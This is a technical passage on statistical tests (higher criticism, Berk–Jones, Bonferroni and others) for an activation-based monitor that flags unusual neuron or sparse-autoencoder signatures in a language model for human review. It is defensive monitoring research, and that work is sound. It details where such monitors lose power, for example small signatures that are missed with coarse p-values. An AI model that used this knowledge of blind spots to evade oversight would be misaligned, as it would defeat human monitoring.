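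M⁺ is the smallest of thousands of tail probabilities, so it isn't the p-value of the whole test. Correcting for that search takes a much smaller adjustment than Bonferroni's, because neighbouring ranks carry nearly the same information. A large-n formula from Moscovich and colleagues puts the 1% threshold near 0.0003, and Li and Siegmund's 3.57 corresponds to a normal tail probability of about 0.0002. The value 0.000018 is below both, so it is small enough for an alarm. Moscovich and colleagues also give an algorithm that computes the exact p-value of any of these one-sided tests, in about a second for 4,000 p-values.

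The table shows the calculation at six ranks.

| Rank i | p(i) | Expected count n·p(i) | HC score | BJ score √(2·LR) | Exact tail probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00006 | 0.25 | 1.52 | 1.14 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.00032 | 1.31 | 3.22 | 2.45 | 0.011 |
| 10 | 0.00070 | 2.87 | 4.21 | 3.28 | 0.00078 |
| 15 | 0.00113 | 4.63 | 4.82 | 3.82 | 0.000099 |
| 20 | 0.00160 | 6.55 | 5.26 | 4.22 | 0.000018 |
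| 40 | 0.00650 | 26.6 | 2.60 | 2.42 | 0.0090 |

Treating the HC score of 5.26 as a z-score gives such an excess a probability of 0.00000007, about 240 times smaller than the exact value of 0.000018. The BJ score gives 0.000012, which is much closer.

The gap is widest at the top of the list. If the smallest p-value were 0.00000001, the HC score at rank 1 would be 156 and the BJ score 4.3. Donoho and Jin prove that BJ never exceeds half the square of HC, and that the two nearly agree when i is only slightly larger than n·p(i). When i is many times larger than n·p(i), BJ grows with the logarithm of their ratio and HC grows much faster. Donoho and Jin regard this as a reason to prefer HC. But HC's scores are also higher on normal inputs, so a larger score doesn't necessarily mean more power at a fixed false alarm rate.

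### Which tests reach the detection boundary?

Donoho and Jin prove that, in the mixture model, both higher criticism and the likelihood-ratio form of Berk–Jones reach the full detection boundary without using β or r. Moscovich and colleagues prove the same for the exact form of Berk–Jones and extend the result to the more general signatures that Cai and Wu studied in normal noise.

*Unification of Rare/Weak Detection Models* (Kipnis, 2021) restates these results in terms of p-values, so that they cover many kinds of data. Its theorem for higher criticism allows p-values that are only approximately uniform under normal behaviour, while its theorem for Berk–Jones requires exact uniformity because the proof relies on the exact distribution of the sorted p-values. Strictly speaking, only the higher criticism theorem covers a monitor that estimates normal behaviour from a finite reference set.

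Not knowing β and r reduces power exactly on the boundary. *Signal detection via Phi-divergences for general mixtures* (2018) shows that tests from a family related to higher criticism and Berk–Jones have no power there in the limit of large n, whereas the likelihood ratio test, which uses the signature's rarity and strength, has some.

The Bonferroni test reaches only part of the boundary. It needs the highest shifted score to exceed the highest normal score, which requires

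r > (1 − √(1−β))²

For β ≥ 3/4 this curve is the detection boundary, so no test does better in the limit. For β < 3/4 it lies above the boundary. The next table converts both curves into shifts for 4,096 neurons.

| Shifted neurons k | Rarity β | Detection boundary | Boundary of the Bonferroni test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.87 | μ = 2.60 | μ = 2.60 |
| 10 | 0.72 | μ = 1.93 | μ = 1.93 |
| 20 | 0.64 | μ = 1.53 | μ = 1.63 |
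| 40 | 0.56 | μ = 0.97 | μ = 1.36 |
| 64 | 0.50 | μ = 0 | μ = 1.19 |

With ten shifted neurons, the Bonferroni test loses almost no sensitivity, even though β is slightly below 3/4. With forty, it needs a shift of about 1.4, when 1.0 should be enough. The zero in the last row holds only in the limit. By the inequality derived earlier, any test at n = 4,096 needs a shift of at least 0.73 for its power to exceed its false alarm rate by 50 percentage points.

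Tests that share a boundary can still perform quite differently with a few thousand neurons.

### Other ways to combine p-values

Methods that control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the neurons they select, have the same boundary as the Bonferroni test. Donoho and Jin proved this for the Benjamini–Hochberg method, and Kipnis proved it for his more general model. Used as an alarm, the method triggers if n·p(i)/i falls below the chosen level at any rank i. In the invented list, that ratio is 0.33 at rank 20 and never drops below 0.24. An alarm at the 5% level would require twenty times as many p-values below some threshold as expected by chance. Higher criticism can detect a much smaller excess because it compares the excess with chance variation, and a threefold excess can be well outside that variation.

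Fisher's method sums −2 log p(i) over all neurons. Under the global null, the sum has mean 2n and variance 4n. For the list, the sum is 8,361, which is 1.3 standard deviations above the null mean of 8,192 (the standard deviation is 128). Donoho and Jin prove that Fisher's method fails whenever β is above 1/2 and μ is at most √(2 log n).

The chi-square sum, the total of the squared scores, works best when more than about √n neurons have shifted. When fewer have, it has much the same weakness as Fisher's method. Forty neurons shifted by 2 add 160 to the sum, or 1.8 times its standard deviation of 91. Counting the scores beyond the best cut-off gives an excess of 2.7 standard deviations.

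### Why not fit the signature by maximum likelihood?

When parameters are unknown, statisticians usually choose the values that fit the data best and test with those. Here the generalised likelihood ratio test would maximise the likelihood over both ε and μ. Donoho and Jin cite earlier proofs that the maximised ratio grows without limit on normal inputs.

The reason is that μ has no meaning when ε is zero, because a shift that affects no neurons can have any size. For a fixed μ and a small ε, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is approximately

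ε S(μ) − ½ ε² n (e^(μ²) − 1), where S(μ) = Σ (e^(μX_i − μ²/2) − 1)

Its largest value over ε ≥ 0 is ½Z(μ)² when Z(μ) is positive, where Z(μ) is S(μ) divided by its standard deviation under the global null. For large shifts, the correlation between Z(μ) and Z(μ′) is about e^(−(μ−μ′)²/2), so two values of μ that differ by 3 give almost unrelated scores. As n grows, the search covers larger values of μ, which adds nearly independent scores that could be high by chance. The standard chi-squared threshold does not account for this, so a monitor that used it would raise too many false alarms.

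A test whose statistic grows on normal inputs is still usable, because a designer can find the threshold by simulation. Higher criticism also grows, at the rate √(2 log log n). But the likelihood ratio depends on the exact shape of the noise, especially when μ is large. At μ = 3, the variance of a single term in S(μ) is e⁹ − 1, or about 8,100, and most of it comes from scores near 6, which 4,096 normal neurons almost never produce. One stray score can therefore dominate the fit. Donoho and Jin say that Ingster found a sound alternative, which maximises over a finite but growing list of signatures, though they consider it complex and closely tied to the model.

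Allowing the shifts to follow any distribution makes the test even more flexible. In *Rate of divergence of the nonparametric likelihood ratio test for Gaussian mixtures*, Jiang and Zhang (2019) prove that its statistic grows at most on the order of log n on normal inputs if the range of possible shifts grows no faster than √(log n / log 9). For n = 4,096, that expression equals 1.9, so the guarantee covers a fairly narrow range of shifts.

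### When the largest score is enough

The case against the Bonferroni test assumes that all affected neurons shift by the same amount. Li and Fithian (2020), in *Optimality of the max test for detecting sparse signals*, instead draw the shifts at random, so some affected neurons move much further than others. They prove that if the distribution of shifts has tails at least as heavy as a bell curve's, testing only the largest score is asymptotically as good as any other test for every detectable signature with β above 1/2.

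A short calculation shows why. Suppose the shifts are normal with mean zero and standard deviation τ. An affected neuron's score then has variance 1 + τ², and the earlier counting argument gives an excess above the cut-off √(2q log n), in units of chance variation, of about

n^(1/2 − β + q(1/2 − 1/(1+τ²)))

If τ is greater than 1, the exponent rises with q, so the strictest cut-off is always best and the monitor loses nothing by checking only the most extreme values. If τ is less than 1, the exponent is negative at every cut-off, and counting cannot detect the signature.

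The theorem has conditions:

- The noise is normal and independent.
- The distribution of shifts keeps its shape as n grows and changes only in scale.
- Its tails are regular, in the sense that doubling a large shift multiplies the logarithm of the tail probability by a factor that settles down to a constant.

The last condition is needed for β below 3/4, and Li and Fithian construct an irregular distribution, with larger shifts than an exponential one, for which the largest score is not optimal. The theorem does not cover the boundary itself.

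Extra variability helps the Bonferroni test in Kipnis's model too. In this model, the affected neurons' scores have variance σ² and the rest have variance 1. If σ² is at least 2, the test is optimal for every β above 1/2. For smaller σ², it is optimal as long as no more than about n^(σ²/4) neurons are affected. With 4,096 neurons, that limit is 8 for σ² = 1 and about 23 for σ² = 1.5.

HC⁺ performs worse when shifts vary widely, because it skips p-values below 1/n, which are the ones the largest shifts produce. At every p-value it uses, chance alone would produce an average of at least one p-value that small, so HC⁺ can reach a threshold of 3.98 only if at least five are that small. It will therefore usually miss one or two neurons with extremely large shifts. Li and Fithian prove that when the shifts have power-law tails, HC⁺ can be powerless even when a test based on the largest score has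 high power.

They also ran simulations with 50,000 scores and shifts drawn from two heavy-tailed distributions. With fewer than about √n affected scores, the largest score, plain higher criticism and Berk–Jones had similar power. They also tested a hybrid that raises an alarm if either the largest score or the chi-square sum is too high, with half the false alarm rate allotted to each. It did at least as well as higher criticism whether the signature was sparse or dense. There is no reason to expect equal shifts in a real network, so the hybrid is a serious competitor. The case for higher criticism and Berk–Jones is strongest when several dozen neurons shift by similar amounts.

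Heavy tails in the noise have the opposite effect. *Detection of Sparse Mixtures* (Arias-Castro and Ying, 2018) considers noise whose tail probabilities fall roughly like e^(−x^a), where a = 2 corresponds to a bell curve and a = 1 to the Laplace distribution. For a > 1, the largest score is optimal only when β is at least 1 − 2^(−a/(a−1)), which is 0.75 for a bell curve and 0.875 at a = 1.5. For a ≤ 1, the largest score is not optimal at any β, while higher criticism and Berk–Jones still reach the boundary. With Laplace noise and ten shifted neurons among 4,096, the boundary is 4.3 standard deviations for the largest score and 2.6 for the best test. With forty shifted neurons, the boundaries are 3.3 and 0.7. The largest score is optimal for every β above 1/2 only when the noise has much lighter tails than a bell curve.

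If the noise follows a power law, higher criticism and Berk–Jones also fall short. Normal neurons then produce so many extreme scores that counting the scores above a cut-off no longer reveals the signature, but the shifted neurons still form a small cluster around μ. Arias-Castro and Ying prove that a scan test, which counts the scores inside every interval instead of above every cut-off, can detect this cluster at the best possible boundary for such noise. In their simulations with 30,000 scores, the scan tests did better when the tails were very heavy, and higher criticism and Berk–Jones did better as the tails became lighter. Scanning is also slower, because 4,096 scores define about 8.4 million intervals for each input.

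## Which test finds more with a few thousand neurons and few false alarms?

Higher criticism and Berk–Jones asymptotically reach the same detection boundary, but with a few thousand neurons and a strict limit on false alarms, one can find many times more than the other. The evidence comes from simulations and calculations with independent scores, not from measurements on a network.

Li and Siegmund simulated the mixture model with 400 to 30,000 scores. Each score had the same small chance of being shifted, so the number of shifted scores varied from run to run. The size of the shifts also varied slightly around μ. The p-values were two-sided, so they counted unusually low scores as well as unusually high ones.

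The table shows the power of each test with 5,000 scores and a false alarm rate of 1%. HC⁺ is the version of higher criticism that skips p-values below 1/n. The Bonferroni and sum-of-squares columns are calculations for the same model with equal shifts, and the other three columns come from Li and Siegmund's simulations.

| Average number shifted | Shift μ | Bonferroni | HC | HC⁺ | BJ | Sum of squares |
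|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.65 | 0.07 |
| 15 | 3 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.18 |
| 400 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.93 |

Plain HC is slightly better than BJ in the first row, worse in the second and useless in the third. It always performs similarly to Bonferroni. BJ does reasonably well throughout, although adding up the squared scores works better when hundreds of neurons have shifted.

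Li and Fithian tested a hybrid that combines the largest score with the sum of squares. It did well in their simulations, where the shifts varied widely. For the case in the middle row, with 15 nearly equal shifts of 3, its calculated power is only about 0.4, because neither part of the test targets the moderately small p-values.

Moscovich and colleagues compared the sum of the scores, the largest score, plain HC and exact BJ on sets of 1,000 and 10,000 scores, with a false alarm rate of 5%. They tried many combinations of how many scores had shifted and by how much. The sum did best when many scores had shifted a little. HC did best when very few had shifted a lot, with the largest score a close second. Exact BJ did best in between.

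Other comparisons show the same pattern. Walther (2011), in *The Average Likelihood Ratio for Large-scale Multiple Testing and Detecting Sparse Mixtures*, put the crossover between HC and BJ near β = 0.75, which is eight neurons out of 4,096. Zhang, Jin and Wu (2017), in *Distributions and Statistical Power of Optimal Signal-Detection Methods In Finite Cases*, calculated power instead of simulating it, and concluded that HC is best for rare signals and BJ is more robust across different signals. *Ensemble methods for testing a global null* (2023) gives the same ordering but notes that with a modest number of scores, it isn't clear that either test has the best power in practice.

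### Why HC needs such a high threshold

The first term of HC, which uses the smallest p-value, exceeds a large threshold b on about one in b² normal inputs. Reducing false alarms by a factor of 100 therefore requires a threshold ten times as high. The threshold is 10 for a false alarm rate of 1%, about 31 for 0.1%, and about 1,000 for one in a million.

Every other rank has to meet the same threshold. Moscovich and colleagues give an example with 100 p-values, half of them below 0.25. Chance predicts 25, so the excess is 5.8 standard deviations, but plain HC would not raise an alarm at the 1% level. Similarly, in the last row of the table above, where 400 scores are shifted by 1, the excess at the best cut-off is typically about three standard deviations. That is often enough for BJ, once the search over cut-offs has found one where chance adds to the excess, but it is far below plain HC's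 threshold of 10.

BJ's threshold rises slowly because its score depends on the logarithm of p(1). With 1,000 scores, Li and Siegmund put it at 3.50 for a false alarm rate of 1% and 4.14 for 0.1%, on the scale √(2·LR). They also discuss an approximation that works well for BJ:

false alarm rate ≈ ½ log(n) · b · φ(b)

Here φ is the standard normal density. For 4,096 neurons and a rate of one in a million, the formula gives a threshold of about 5.7.

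### A monitor that checks millions of inputs

A false alarm rate of 1% is common in statistical papers, but a monitor that runs on every request needs a much lower rate, perhaps one in a million.

With a stricter false-alarm rate, more of the 4,096 p-values must fall below 0.001 before each test raises an alarm at that cut-off. Chance alone predicts about four. These figures are calculated from the thresholds.

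| False alarm rate | HC | HC⁺ | BJ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 | 13 | 14 |
| 0.1% | 67 | 15 | 16 |
| One in a million | over 2,000 | about 22 | 21 |

Making false alarms 10,000 times rarer takes only seven more small p-values with BJ, but half the neurons in the layer with HC. In practice, HC can then raise an alarm only because of one or two extremely small p-values, and its cut-off for the smallest p-value is the same as Bonferroni's.

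Suppose 40 neurons have shifted upwards by 3, and the monitor uses one-sided p-values. On average, about 23 p-values fall below 0.001, so BJ detects the signature at least 70% of the time at a false alarm rate of one in a million. At the same rate, HC and Bonferroni detect the signature about 3% of the time, because they need a score of about 6.2 from a single neuron.

Even HC's advantage for the rarest signatures mostly disappears. If three neurons have shifted by 5, BJ has a power of about 45% at this rate and HC about 30%. With two neurons shifted by 5.5, the tests are about equal. HC and Bonferroni are clearly better only when a single neuron has shifted strongly, and their advantage is modest, since BJ needs that neuron to score about 6.7 and they need about 6.2.

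Li and Siegmund simulated a problem with much the same structure, based on a search for stretches of DNA where some people have extra or missing copies. The simulation used 674 DNA sequences and 40,929 positions, and searched intervals of up to 20 positions. The sequences correspond to neurons and the intervals to inputs. There are more than 800,000 overlapping intervals to test, so keeping the overall false alarm rate at 5% means a rate of about six in a hundred million for each test.

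The HC search started at the fourth smallest p-value because the full version is very sensitive to the first few. Even so, its threshold was 20.0, compared with 9.3 for HC⁺ and 5.98 for a slightly modified BJ. When 1% of the sequences carried a shift of 2 at each affected position, HC found 41% of the affected intervals, HC⁺ 10% and BJ 42%. When 9% carried a shift of 1, HC found 21%, HC⁺ 35% and BJ 42%. BJ did at least as well as the other two in all eleven settings tested.

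### How far practice lies from the limit theory

The detection boundary for 15 shifted scores among 5,000 is μ = 1.8. In Li and Siegmund's simulations the shift was 3, well above the boundary, but the best of their tests detected the signature only about 60% of the time.

Not knowing the best cut-off explains little of this. A monitor that counts only scores beyond 3.5 in either direction, which is close to the best single cut-off for this signature, has 54% power at a 1% false alarm rate. BJ has 62%, even though it has to search across cut-offs. The likelihood ratio test uses all the scores, with ε and μ known, and Moscovich and colleagues found that it can have much more power than both HC and BJ at n = 10,000. But a monitor that doesn't know what the signature looks like can't use that test.

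Knowing the direction of the shift helps more. If the monitor counts only scores above +3.5, half as many normal scores pass the threshold, and the power rises from 54% to about 69%. The benefit is smaller when a few neurons have shifted a lot. When an average of five scores in 1,000 are shifted by 4, Li and Siegmund report a power of 85% for HC with two-sided p-values and 89% with one-sided ones.

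By the same kind of calculation, with two-sided p-values, detecting 15 shifted scores among 5,000 with 90% power at a 1% false alarm rate requires a shift of about 3.5. That is twice the boundary, so a designer could double the boundary for a rough first guess at the shift needed for signatures of this size.

Adding neurons closes the gap only slowly. Walther simulated signatures somewhat above the boundary with 10,000 and a million scores. Even with a million, both HC and BJ had low power over a wide range of rarities, and the difference between them was larger than the gain from using 100 times as many scores. He concluded that the limit theory is uninformative up to at least a million scores, and that simulations are a better guide to choosing a test.

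### What the remedies cost

The simplest way to lower HC's high threshold is to start the search at a later rank. At a false alarm rate of one in a million, starting at the second smallest p-value lowers the threshold from about 1,000 to a little over 50, and starting at the fourth lowers it to about 15. These thresholds are still high. Moscovich and colleagues likewise remark that removing the first p-value doesn't solve the problem, since the second and third can also produce very large scores by chance. But a search starting at the fourth p-value can't detect a signature of one neuron, however large its shift, and will nearly always miss one of two or three.

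HC⁺ keeps its threshold much lower. Donoho and Jin found by simulation that with 5,000 scores its threshold rises only from 3.97 at 1% to 5.02 at 0.1%. The cost is clearest when very few scores have shifted. Li and Siegmund tried an average of two scores shifted by 5 among 1,000, at a false alarm rate of 0.1%. HC⁺ has a threshold of 4.97 there and needs at least six small p-values to reach it. It detected the signature 4% of the time, compared with 67% for plain HC and 60% for BJ. (No test could have done much better than 86%, because in 14% of runs no score had shifted.)

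The 2008 version of HC, which divides by the standard deviation of the i-th smallest p-value, has a similar weakness. Its score at rank i can't be much more than √i, so one tiny p-value contributes at most 1, and a score of 3 requires about nine small p-values. In the simulations by Moscovich and colleagues, this version was worse than at least one of the other tests at every combination of rarity and strength.

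Of the tests compared, BJ falls behind by the least. In Li and Siegmund's simulations, it trailed plain HC by 4 to 7 percentage points when only a handful of scores had shifted and beat it in every other case. The exact form of BJ puts every rank on the same probability scale, but Moscovich and colleagues found that it performed about as well as the likelihood-ratio form.

Some tests may do better than BJ by averaging over ranks instead of picking the best rank. Walther's test averages the likelihood ratios e^LR(i), giving half the total weight to the smallest p-value and dividing the rest among ranks 2 to n/2 in proportion to 1/i. For the invented list of 4,096 p-values in the previous section, rank 20 alone adds about 25 to the average, which exceeds the threshold of about 6 for a 5% false alarm rate. In Walther's simulations, the test matched HC for the rarest signatures and BJ for the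 less rare ones.

Li and Siegmund also compared BJ with an earlier method by Siegmund, Yakir and Zhang, which requires a guess at the fraction of sequences that have shifted. They ran it with two guesses, 0.5% and 20%, and split the false alarm rate equally between them. In the DNA setting, when 0.5% of the sequences carried the signal, this method detected it 62% of the time, compared with 52% for BJ. When 10% carried it, the figures were 75% and 56%. The earlier method detected the signal more often than BJ in all seven cases, including those where neither guess was close to the true fraction.

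These results suggest that BJ isn't the most powerful choice when detection is the only aim. Li and Siegmund caution that Walther's test doesn't seem useful for estimating how many scores have shifted or for identifying them. That matters less for a monitor that only sends flagged outputs to a human reviewer.

### Finding the threshold

The classical formula for HC's threshold is badly wrong at these sizes. It treats the excess as normally distributed at every cut-off, but this fails for the smallest p-values. This error doesn't affect the formula's proof because, as n grows, the smallest (log n)⁵ p-values almost never produce the largest score. But for n = 4,096, (log n)⁵ is about 40,000, ten times the number of p-values, so this argument doesn't apply.

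In Walther's simulations, a threshold meant to give HC a 5% false alarm rate gave 19% with 10,000 scores and still gave 18% with a million. The threshold from the corresponding formula for BJ gave 6.4% and 6.2%.

The error is much worse at strict false-alarm rates. For 4,096 neurons and a target of one false alarm per million normal inputs, the formula puts HC's threshold at 8.3. The first term alone exceeds 8.3 on about 1.4% of normal inputs, so the monitor would raise about 14,000 false alarms per million.

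Simulation avoids this problem but needs many runs. Donoho and Jin used 100,000, so at a false alarm rate of 0.1% only about 100 runs exceeded the threshold. Their HC thresholds for different values of n range from 30.3 to 32.0, and much of that variation is probably noise. The same precision at a false alarm rate of one in a million would take about 100 million runs, or about 400 billion simulated p-values for a layer of 4,096 neurons.

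For independent p-values, a computer can calculate the threshold exactly:

1. Choose a trial threshold b. For each rank i, find the largest value of p(i) at which the test's score still reaches b.
2. Calculate the probability that all n sorted uniform p-values stay above these limits. One minus this probability is the false alarm rate.
3. Raise or lower b by repeated bisection until the rate is the one required.

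The second step is the hard one. Moscovich and colleagues' algorithm takes a number of operations proportional to n², but rounding errors make it unreliable above about 30,000 p-values. *Fast calculation of p-values for one-sided Kolmogorov-Smirnov type statistics* (Moscovich, 2020) describes a faster and more stable one. This algorithm tracks the probability distribution of the number of p-values found so far as the cut-off moves along. It advances about √n limits at a time, then subtracts the cases in which some p-value crossed a limit on the way.

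This routine takes 0.15 seconds for 10,000 p-values and works for several hundred thousand, enough for all 131,072 neurons across the layers of OPT 6.7B. It also calculates power if each limit is replaced with the probability that a p-value falls below it when the signature is present.

HC⁺ needs an extra step because it leaves out some p-values according to their size. Zhang and colleagues give exact formulas for this and other restricted searches, and their R package SetTest implements them. The computation for HC⁺ is again proportional to n².

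A designer has to find the threshold only once. Each input then requires sorting a few thousand p-values and calculating one score per rank, which takes little computation compared with running the language model. But the exact methods require independent neurons, so correlated neurons need different thresholds.

### Which test for how many neurons?

The table gives the best test for a layer of 4,096 neurons when the affected neurons shift by similar amounts. The boundaries between rows are approximate.

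| Neurons shifted | False alarm rate 1% | One in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | Bonferroni or HC | Bonferroni, with BJ close behind |
| 3 to 8 | HC, with BJ close behind | BJ |
| 8 to 64 | BJ | BJ |
| Several hundred | Sum of squares | Sum of squares |

Of the three main tests, BJ is the safest default for someone who doesn't know how many neurons will shift, particularly if false alarms must be very rare. If hundreds might shift, it makes sense to also run the sum of squares, giving each test half the allowed false alarm rate. Halving a rate of one in a million raises BJ's threshold only from about 5.7 to 5.8.

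If the shifts are very unequal, the relevant row is the one that matches the number of large shifts. With only a few large shifts, Bonferroni does about as well as BJ at a false alarm rate of 1%.

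## How is each neuron's p-value obtained?

The calculations so far assume that p-values are exactly uniform on normal inputs. A monitor has to compute each neuron's p-value from a finite set of reference activations, and any errors carry over into the combined test.

### Ranking an activation against the reference set

Suppose the reference set has B inputs. Rateike and colleagues compute a neuron's p-value on a new input as

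p = (1 + number of reference activations at least as large) / (B + 1)

When B = 1,000 and 50 reference values equal or exceed an activation, its p-value is 51/1,001, or about 0.051. An activation that exceeds all the reference values gets a p-value of 1/1,001.

If the new input comes from the same source as the reference inputs and there are no ties, its activation is equally likely to have any of the B + 1 possible ranks. So the p-value is at or below j/(B + 1) with probability exactly j/(B + 1), no matter how skewed or heavy-tailed the neuron's activations are.

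This guarantee is an average over the reference sets that the builders might have collected. With one particular set of 1,000, a given neuron's chance of exceeding its highest reference value could be well above or below 1/1,001, and for about a tenth of neurons it is more than 2.3 times that figure. This has little effect on a test that counts neurons, because the errors mostly cancel over thousands of them.

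The p-value for unusually low activations comes from counting the reference values that are less than or equal to the observed value. A simple two-sided version doubles the smaller of the p-values for high and low activations, so its lowest possible value is 2/(B + 1).

The p-value calculation needs a rule for ties, because a tied activation has no single rank. If a new activation equals 200 reference values and 50 others are higher, its rank could be anything from 51 to 251. Rateike and colleagues calculate the p-values at both ends of the range and pick a random value between them. Counting every tie as "at least as large" also gives a valid p-value, but a larger one than necessary.

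### How many reference inputs does a test need?

With B reference inputs, a rank p-value can't fall below 1/(B + 1), which is about 0.001 for B = 1,000. The table shows how many reference inputs a one-sided p-value needs to reach some of the earlier sections' cut-offs for a layer of 4,096 neurons.

| Purpose | Cut-off | Reference inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Best single cut-off for 40 neurons shifted by 2 | 0.00034 | about 3,000 |
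| Bonferroni test, false alarm rate 1% | 0.0000024 | about 410,000 |
| Bonferroni test, one in a million | 0.00000000024 | about 4.1 billion |

With 1,000 reference inputs, the Bonferroni test at 1% can never raise an alarm. Drawing a random number between 0 and 1/1,001 as the p-value for a neuron that exceeds all its reference values would make the p-value exactly uniform, but even a neuron with an enormous shift would then pass the Bonferroni cut-off only about one time in 400.

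A monitor that scores individual tokens could collect 410,000 reference activations from a few hundred long documents. But tokens from the same document resemble one another, so these activations would provide less information about the tail of the distribution than activations from 410,000 unrelated inputs.

HC and BJ still work with coarse p-values, but these p-values don't show how far a neuron has shifted once it is above all its reference values. On a normal input, about four of the 4,096 neurons exceed all 1,000 of their reference values. At a false alarm rate of 1%, either test raises an alarm at that cut-off only if about 13 or 14 neurons exceed all of theirs. A signature of three neurons therefore goes undetected, however large its shifts, as it would with any test that leaves out the strict cut-offs. Coarse p-values do remove the unstable first term of plain HC, so plain HC then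 behaves much like HC⁺.

For signatures of moderate size, the loss of power depends on the shift. In calculations that assume independent, normally distributed neurons, BJ's power drops from about 90% with exact p-values to about 25% with 1,000 reference inputs when ten neurons are shifted by 4 and the false alarm rate is 1%. Under the same assumptions, with 40 neurons shifted by 3 and a false alarm rate of one in a million, the same change lowers its power from at least 70% to a little over half.

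Ranking itself loses little sensitivity when the evidence is spread over many moderately high values. *Distribution-Free Detection of Structured Anomalies* (Arias-Castro, Castro and colleagues, 2015) studied how to detect a stretch of raised values in a long sequence. If the noise is normally distributed and the stretch isn't too short, a test that ranks the values needs a signal only 1.023 times as large as a test that uses the values themselves.

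### What real activations look like

Assuming a normal distribution and calculating its tail can give smaller p-values, but whether that is reasonable depends partly on which numbers the monitor reads. *Expected Attention* (2025) cites earlier work in which the numbers entering a model's attention and feed-forward layers looked roughly normal, while those inside the layers looked more like a Laplace distribution. Its own measurements of the numbers entering the feed-forward layers also fit a normal distribution, apart from a few heavy-tailed outliers. The normal assumption is therefore less suitable for neurons inside a feed-forward layer than for the numbers entering it.

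Assuming normality can make p-values far too small. At 4.57 standard deviations, the Bonferroni cut-off for 4,096 neurons, the tail probability of a Laplace distribution is 0.00078, which is 320 times that of a normal distribution. If every neuron followed a Laplace distribution, a monitor that assumed normality would raise an alarm on about 96% of harmless inputs instead of 1%. If only one neuron in a hundred followed a Laplace distribution, the false alarm rate would still be about 4%.

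Some neurons often output exactly zero, so their activations don't follow a continuous curve. The activation function ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, and some recent language models use its square. *BitSparse* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that 92.7% of feed-forward activations in the 8-billion-parameter model Nemotron-H were exactly zero. In a much smaller model, the share rose from about 50% at the start of training to 82%. However, *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) notes that most modern models use smoother functions, which produce many values near zero but none exactly zero.

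Exact zeros are also common in sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a much longer list of non-negative features, nearly all of them zero on any token (*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) gives the formal definition). A monitor can test these features instead of neurons. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64 features are active per token, and one experiment uses 8,192 features in total. The autoencoder in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026) has 4,096 features, with 32 active per token.

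Features differ greatly in how often they are active. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) counted activations over 500,000 samples. One feature was active on 99.3% of them and another on only 159, or 0.03%. A reference set of 1,000 samples would probably contain no activations of the second feature, so any activation, weak or strong, would get the smallest possible p-value. A p-value for low activations is useless for this feature because it is usually at zero and can't go lower, whereas a zero is unusual for the first feature.

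At the other extreme, a few neurons have enormous values. According to *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025), these "massive activations" are 1,000 to 10,000 times the typical size in their layer and can stay nearly constant across inputs. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but no more than 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B and OLMo-7B.

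Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, traced massive activations in six models to a single number entering one feed-forward layer, which produces them when that number is extreme enough. This on-off behaviour makes standardised scores misleading. Suppose a neuron is at 8,000 on 2% of tokens and near zero on the rest. Its average is 160 and its standard deviation is 1,120, so each large value scores 7.0. A Gaussian tail gives that score a probability of about one in a trillion, although it occurs on one token in fifty. A rank p-value would be 0.02 or below, spread uniformly over that range on normal inputs.

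An example of the damage comes from genetics, where Donoho and Jin tested 3,571 genes for differences between two types of leukaemia. The scores didn't fit the distribution that theory predicted, so they first re-standardised them by subtracting the average over all genes and dividing by the standard deviation. HC was then 6.1, with a p-value of about 0.00005 if genes that don't differ between the two types have normally distributed scores. When they instead estimated the p-value by shuffling the measurements within each gene and recomputing HC 1,000 times, it was about 0.01, which is 200 times larger.

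### Fitting a curve to the tail

A compromise is to use ranks for ordinary activations and fit a curve to the highest reference values. The standard choice is the generalised Pareto distribution. If k of the B reference values exceed a threshold, and a new activation exceeds it by y, then

p = (k/B) · (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ sets the shape. A positive ξ means a heavy tail that falls like a power law. As ξ approaches zero, the tail becomes exponential. A negative ξ means the distribution has an upper limit, and any value beyond it gets a p-value of exactly zero.

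A single p-value of zero is a serious problem for a monitor, because it triggers the Bonferroni test and makes HC infinite. *permApprox* (Peschel, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2026) shows how often zeros occur in a related setting, where the reference values come from shuffling the labels of two groups. With 1,000 shuffles and 50 observations per group, an established version of the method gave zeros for nearly half of the tests. With large groups, almost all of its p-values were zero. Earlier remedies, such as cubing all the values first, made the p-values much too large.

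Their own remedy forces the fitted upper limit to lie beyond the observed value by a safety margin. By default, the method fits the curve to the top quarter of the reference values, or to a smaller part of the tail if the fit is poor. If no threshold gives an acceptable fit, it uses the rank p-value. In their simulations, the method never produced a p-value of zero and stayed closer to the true p-values than the alternatives, although it became somewhat conservative as the groups grew.

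The constraint can't supply information that the reference set lacks. Suppose a neuron's tail is truly exponential and its activation has a true p-value of 0.0000024. With 250 reference values above the threshold, the standard error of ξ is about 0.06. Even if σ is exactly right, overestimating ξ by one standard error gives a p-value of 0.00004, and underestimating it by as much gives 0.0000000003. Among 4,096 neurons, the smallest p-value will often belong to a neuron whose fitted tail is too light. This error affects BJ less when its evidence comes from dozens of p-values near 0.001, because the curve then has to extend only slightly beyond the reference values.

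### Testing a batch of inputs

Averages are closer to normal than single activations are. If the monitor can wait for a batch of m inputs, it can compute a t-statistic for each neuron:

T = √m · (batch average − normal average) / S

where S is the neuron's standard deviation within the batch. Delaigle, Hall and Jin (2010), in *Robustness and accuracy of methods for high dimensional data analysis*, explain why dividing by S helps. A few huge values raise both the average and S, so their effects partly cancel. The normal tail is then accurate for scores up to nearly m^(1/6), as long as the activations have a finite third moment. Dividing by a known standard deviation instead would require much lighter tails.

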